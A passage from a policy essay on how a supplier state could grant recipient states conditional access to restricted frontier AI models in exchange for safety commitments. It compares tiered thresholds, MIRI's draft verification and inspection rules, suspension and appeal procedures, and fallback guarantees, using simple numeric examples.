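A supplier can also fund some preparations before the state meets any conditions. If the supplier funds an incident-reporting office and the state later backs out, it loses little money, and the office might still be useful.

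### One threshold or several tiers

With a single threshold, a state either meets all the commitments and gets the whole restricted tier, or gets none of it. This design is easy to explain and leaves less room for special deals, but it excludes states that would have accepted only some of the commitments.

Suppose that the full commitments place a burden of 1.2 on a state with no large data centres and 2.4 on a state that is courting data-centre investors. The supplier always excludes non-signatories and never excludes signatories, so signing gives each state access worth 1.5, plus other benefits worth 0.5. The first state joins because it gains 0.8 overall (1.5 + 0.5 − 1.2). The second stays out because joining would leave it 0.4 worse off.

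The supplier could add a lower tier that requires half as much and brings half the separate benefit. The second state would join if this tier's access were worth at least 0.95 to it. But if that access were worth more than 1.15 to the first state, the first state would switch to the lower tier and drop some of its commitments. The lower tier therefore works as intended only if its access is worth between 0.95 and 1.15. A supplier that does not know other governments' costs could easily miss this narrow range, and with dozens of different states there may be no value that suits them all.

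Tiers can also apply to activities. Under MIRI's draft, a developer could do a training run of less than 10²² operations without telling the agency. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the state would have to report the run in advance, and it would be approved automatically after 30 days unless the agency objected or asked for more time. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal unless the agency authorised an exception. This concentrates the checks on larger runs, but gives developers a strong incentive to get more capability out of runs just below each limit.

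States also have to decide who can apply. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* observes that a club of like-minded countries can make decisions more easily but may find it harder to recruit others later. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be members. A democracies-only rule might serve other goals, but it would weaken the incentive to adopt safety commitments, because an autocracy could not earn access by testing models or reporting incidents.

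### What counts as compliance

O'Keefe would check whether members comply by combining inspections by an international body, members' reviews of each other, and intelligence and police work by the most influential members. Each method has weaknesses that the others may partly make up for. For example, reviewers might be lenient with allies, and a government that learned of a breach through spying might not want to reveal how it found out.

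MIRI's draft shows what verifying a limit on training could require. A state would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities it had declared to the agency. It would then update its register of these groups every 90 days. The agency could watch the facilities with cameras, measure their power use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched.

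Smaller groups of chips could stay outside the declared facilities because they are slow. Running continuously at full speed, 16 H100s would need about a week for 10²² operations and about two years for 10²⁴. A state could still evade the limit by secretly connecting several small groups, so the draft also asks governments to monitor chip sales.

If the agency suspected a hidden site, a majority of its council could order an inspection. The state would have to open the site within 24 hours, but it would face no more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council raised the limit. Both the accused state and the state that requested the inspection would have to approve the inspectors. This would offer some protection against spying, though a state could delay an inspection by refusing to agree on inspectors in advance.

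Few recipient states would accept all this for a restricted tier. In the tiered example, the heaviest acceptable burden is 2 even if the supplier keeps all its promises, and the burden of permanent inspectors in commercial data centres could easily be higher. There would be much less to inspect in a state without large data centres. The scheme could require working incident reporting and a register of any new data centres from such a state, and reserve the more intrusive checks for states that could train a dangerous model.

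### Who can suspend access, and how quickly

If the supplier alone can suspend access, it can respond quickly to a breach. But a recipient state might fear losing the model over a trade dispute, which would give it less reason to sign. O'Keefe expects that allies who cooperate on export controls may eventually want procedures to restrain their more powerful partners.

MIRI's draft contains a procedure that an access scheme could adapt. A state accused of a breach would acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this did not settle the matter, the complaint could go to a council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, but each state would have one vote, so neither of the two suppliers, the United States and China, could block a decision alone. The council could demand extra monitoring, take away AI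 hardware or call for sanctions.

A vote protects a signatory from one hostile government, but not from a hostile majority. The council's decision would also be hard to enforce, because the supplier's companies control the computers that run the models. If the council voted to keep a state connected but the United States ordered an American company to disconnect it, the company would probably obey its own government.

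A provider sometimes has to suspend access before a vote can be held, for example when attackers have taken over a government's account. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the agency could change certain technical limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the changes would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. The same rule could apply to emergency suspensions. A supplier could abuse this rule by declaring one emergency after another, so the agreement should require a vote before any renewal.

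In other cases, notice gives a state time to switch models. The notice periods in existing proposals apply to leaving an agreement, not to losing a model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. A member could then leave in time to respond if a country outside the agreement began building one. MIRI's draft requires 12 months, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large clusters of chips. For hosted access, the notice period should depend on how long users need to move to an alternative.

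A long notice period can make the penalty meaningless. If open-weight models catch up with the restricted model in four months, a state given four months' notice can replace it by the time access ends. The supplier could instead withhold new models immediately and keep the existing ones running during the notice period. Hospitals and power companies would have time to switch, while the state would start to fall behind the signatories at once.

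A state whose access is suspended also needs a way to appeal, preferably to a panel that the supplier did not choose. Appeals would be difficult if the evidence came from spies or described an unpatched security flaw. The panel might have to hear that evidence in secret, which would make its decisions harder for the state's public to accept.

### How a state gets access back

The American order of June 2026 had no published criteria, so foreign users could not know what would end it. A suspension should come with a written list of what the state must do to regain access. MIRI's draft has a similar rule for the much more drastic measures it would allow, such as sabotaging or attacking a data centre to stop the development of superintelligence. A state that took such action would have to announce what would make it stop, and end the action once the agency certified that the dangerous activity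 had ceased.

Good conditions are hard to write. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that accuracy and verifiability usually conflict when states decide how to relax limits on AI, and the same is true of restoring access. "The state has a culture of safety" might describe what the supplier cares about, but governments could argue at length about whether a state meets that condition. "The state has reported three test incidents in a row" is easy to check, but a government could arrange to pass the test and neglect real incidents.

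A fixed suspension avoids this argument, but a state can wait for it to end. It also has to be long enough to deter a breach. In the tiered example, a state that cheats for a year saves 0.7, assuming it also loses the separate benefit of its commitments. To offset this saving, the suspension has to last at least 5.6 months if the supplier is certain to detect the cheating, or 11.2 months if the chance of detection is one half.

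Combining a minimum suspension with staged restoration may work best. Once the minimum period ended, the state would regain some access with each check it passed. If it had to correct every fault before regaining any access, it might give up and move permanently to another supplier.

### Guarantees for states that comply

A compliant state also needs protection against the supplier withdrawing its access. In the tiered example, a state has no reason to sign if it thinks signatories have more than a 53 per cent chance of losing access, even if non-signatories always lose it.

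A model's developer cannot provide this protection alone. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that during the June order, customers who used Anthropic's models through large cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty applied to the developer. The guarantee therefore has to come from the developer's government, preferably in a form that the next administration cannot easily cancel.

A government is unlikely to promise access in all circumstances, but it could promise to publish its reasons for restricting access and to consult signatories first except in an emergency. Woodward and Rogoyski compare such assurances to those that states seek for energy and defence supplies. They also suggest adding guarantees of continued service to the packages of chips, cloud computing and models that supplier states promote abroad. Some recipients could offer something in return. The Netherlands has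 the leading maker of the machines used to produce advanced chips, and Taiwan has the leading chip manufacturer. Smaller states would probably have to negotiate together.

A fallback model would make the guarantee less dependent on trust. Suppose a state thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of losing access even if it signs, while non-signatories always lose it. The expected gain in access from signing is then only 0.6, less than the 0.7 the state needs to join. If the supplier promises signatories that lose access a fallback worth 0.5 more than the state's other substitutes, signing gains the state another 0.3 (60 per cent of 0.5). The total is then 0.9, so the state joins.

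If the state stored the fallback model's weights on its own territory, as Woodward and Rogoyski advise, a foreign government could not switch the model off. But the state could then break the agreement and keep the fallback, which is the kind of cheating that concerns O'Keefe, and it would lose only 1 in access instead of 1.5. Using an older model without dangerous capabilities as the fallback would reduce the safety risk, but it might not be worth 0.5 more than a free open-weight model.

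The supplier could offer money instead. It would deposit a sum with a third party, and an independent panel would release the money to the state if the state lost access without breaking its commitments. A state that cheated would get nothing, so the penalty for cheating would stay the same. However, a payment would not itself defend a power grid, and the United States may be unwilling to let a foreign panel judge its national security decisions.

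### What suppliers promise in return

Conditional access looks unfair if the supplier demands commitments it does not accept itself. In autumn 2026, the EU and twenty countries, including Germany, South Africa, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. The United States, China and India did not sign, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express. In the same weeks, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any centralised international control of AI. Many recipient states were therefore already asking for more oversight than the suppliers would accept.

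An agreement that exempts the suppliers could make other states less willing to join. If resentment of that exemption eliminated the separate benefit of 0.5 in the tiered example, the required selectivity would rise from 0.47 to 0.8.

O'Keefe's scheme and MIRI's draft would both bind the suppliers. O'Keefe would require members to regulate their own frontier developers. He recognises that governments may be lenient with companies they see as national champions, and that asking governments to regulate their own AI projects may be harder still. MIRI's draft would give inspectors continuous access to large American and Chinese data centres. Equal duties would remove much of the unfairness, but they also give the suppliers a reason to refuse the whole agreement.

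A supplier could make smaller commitments that still mattered to the other signatories, such as reporting its own companies' serious incidents, sharing the results of tests before release, and allowing members' safety institutes to run their own tests. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that frontier AI development and deployment can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If the supplier stopped sharing its test results, signatories could refuse to run its newest models in hospitals or power stations. That would reduce the supplier's sales and, unlike abandoning their own safety commitments, would not make anyone less safe.
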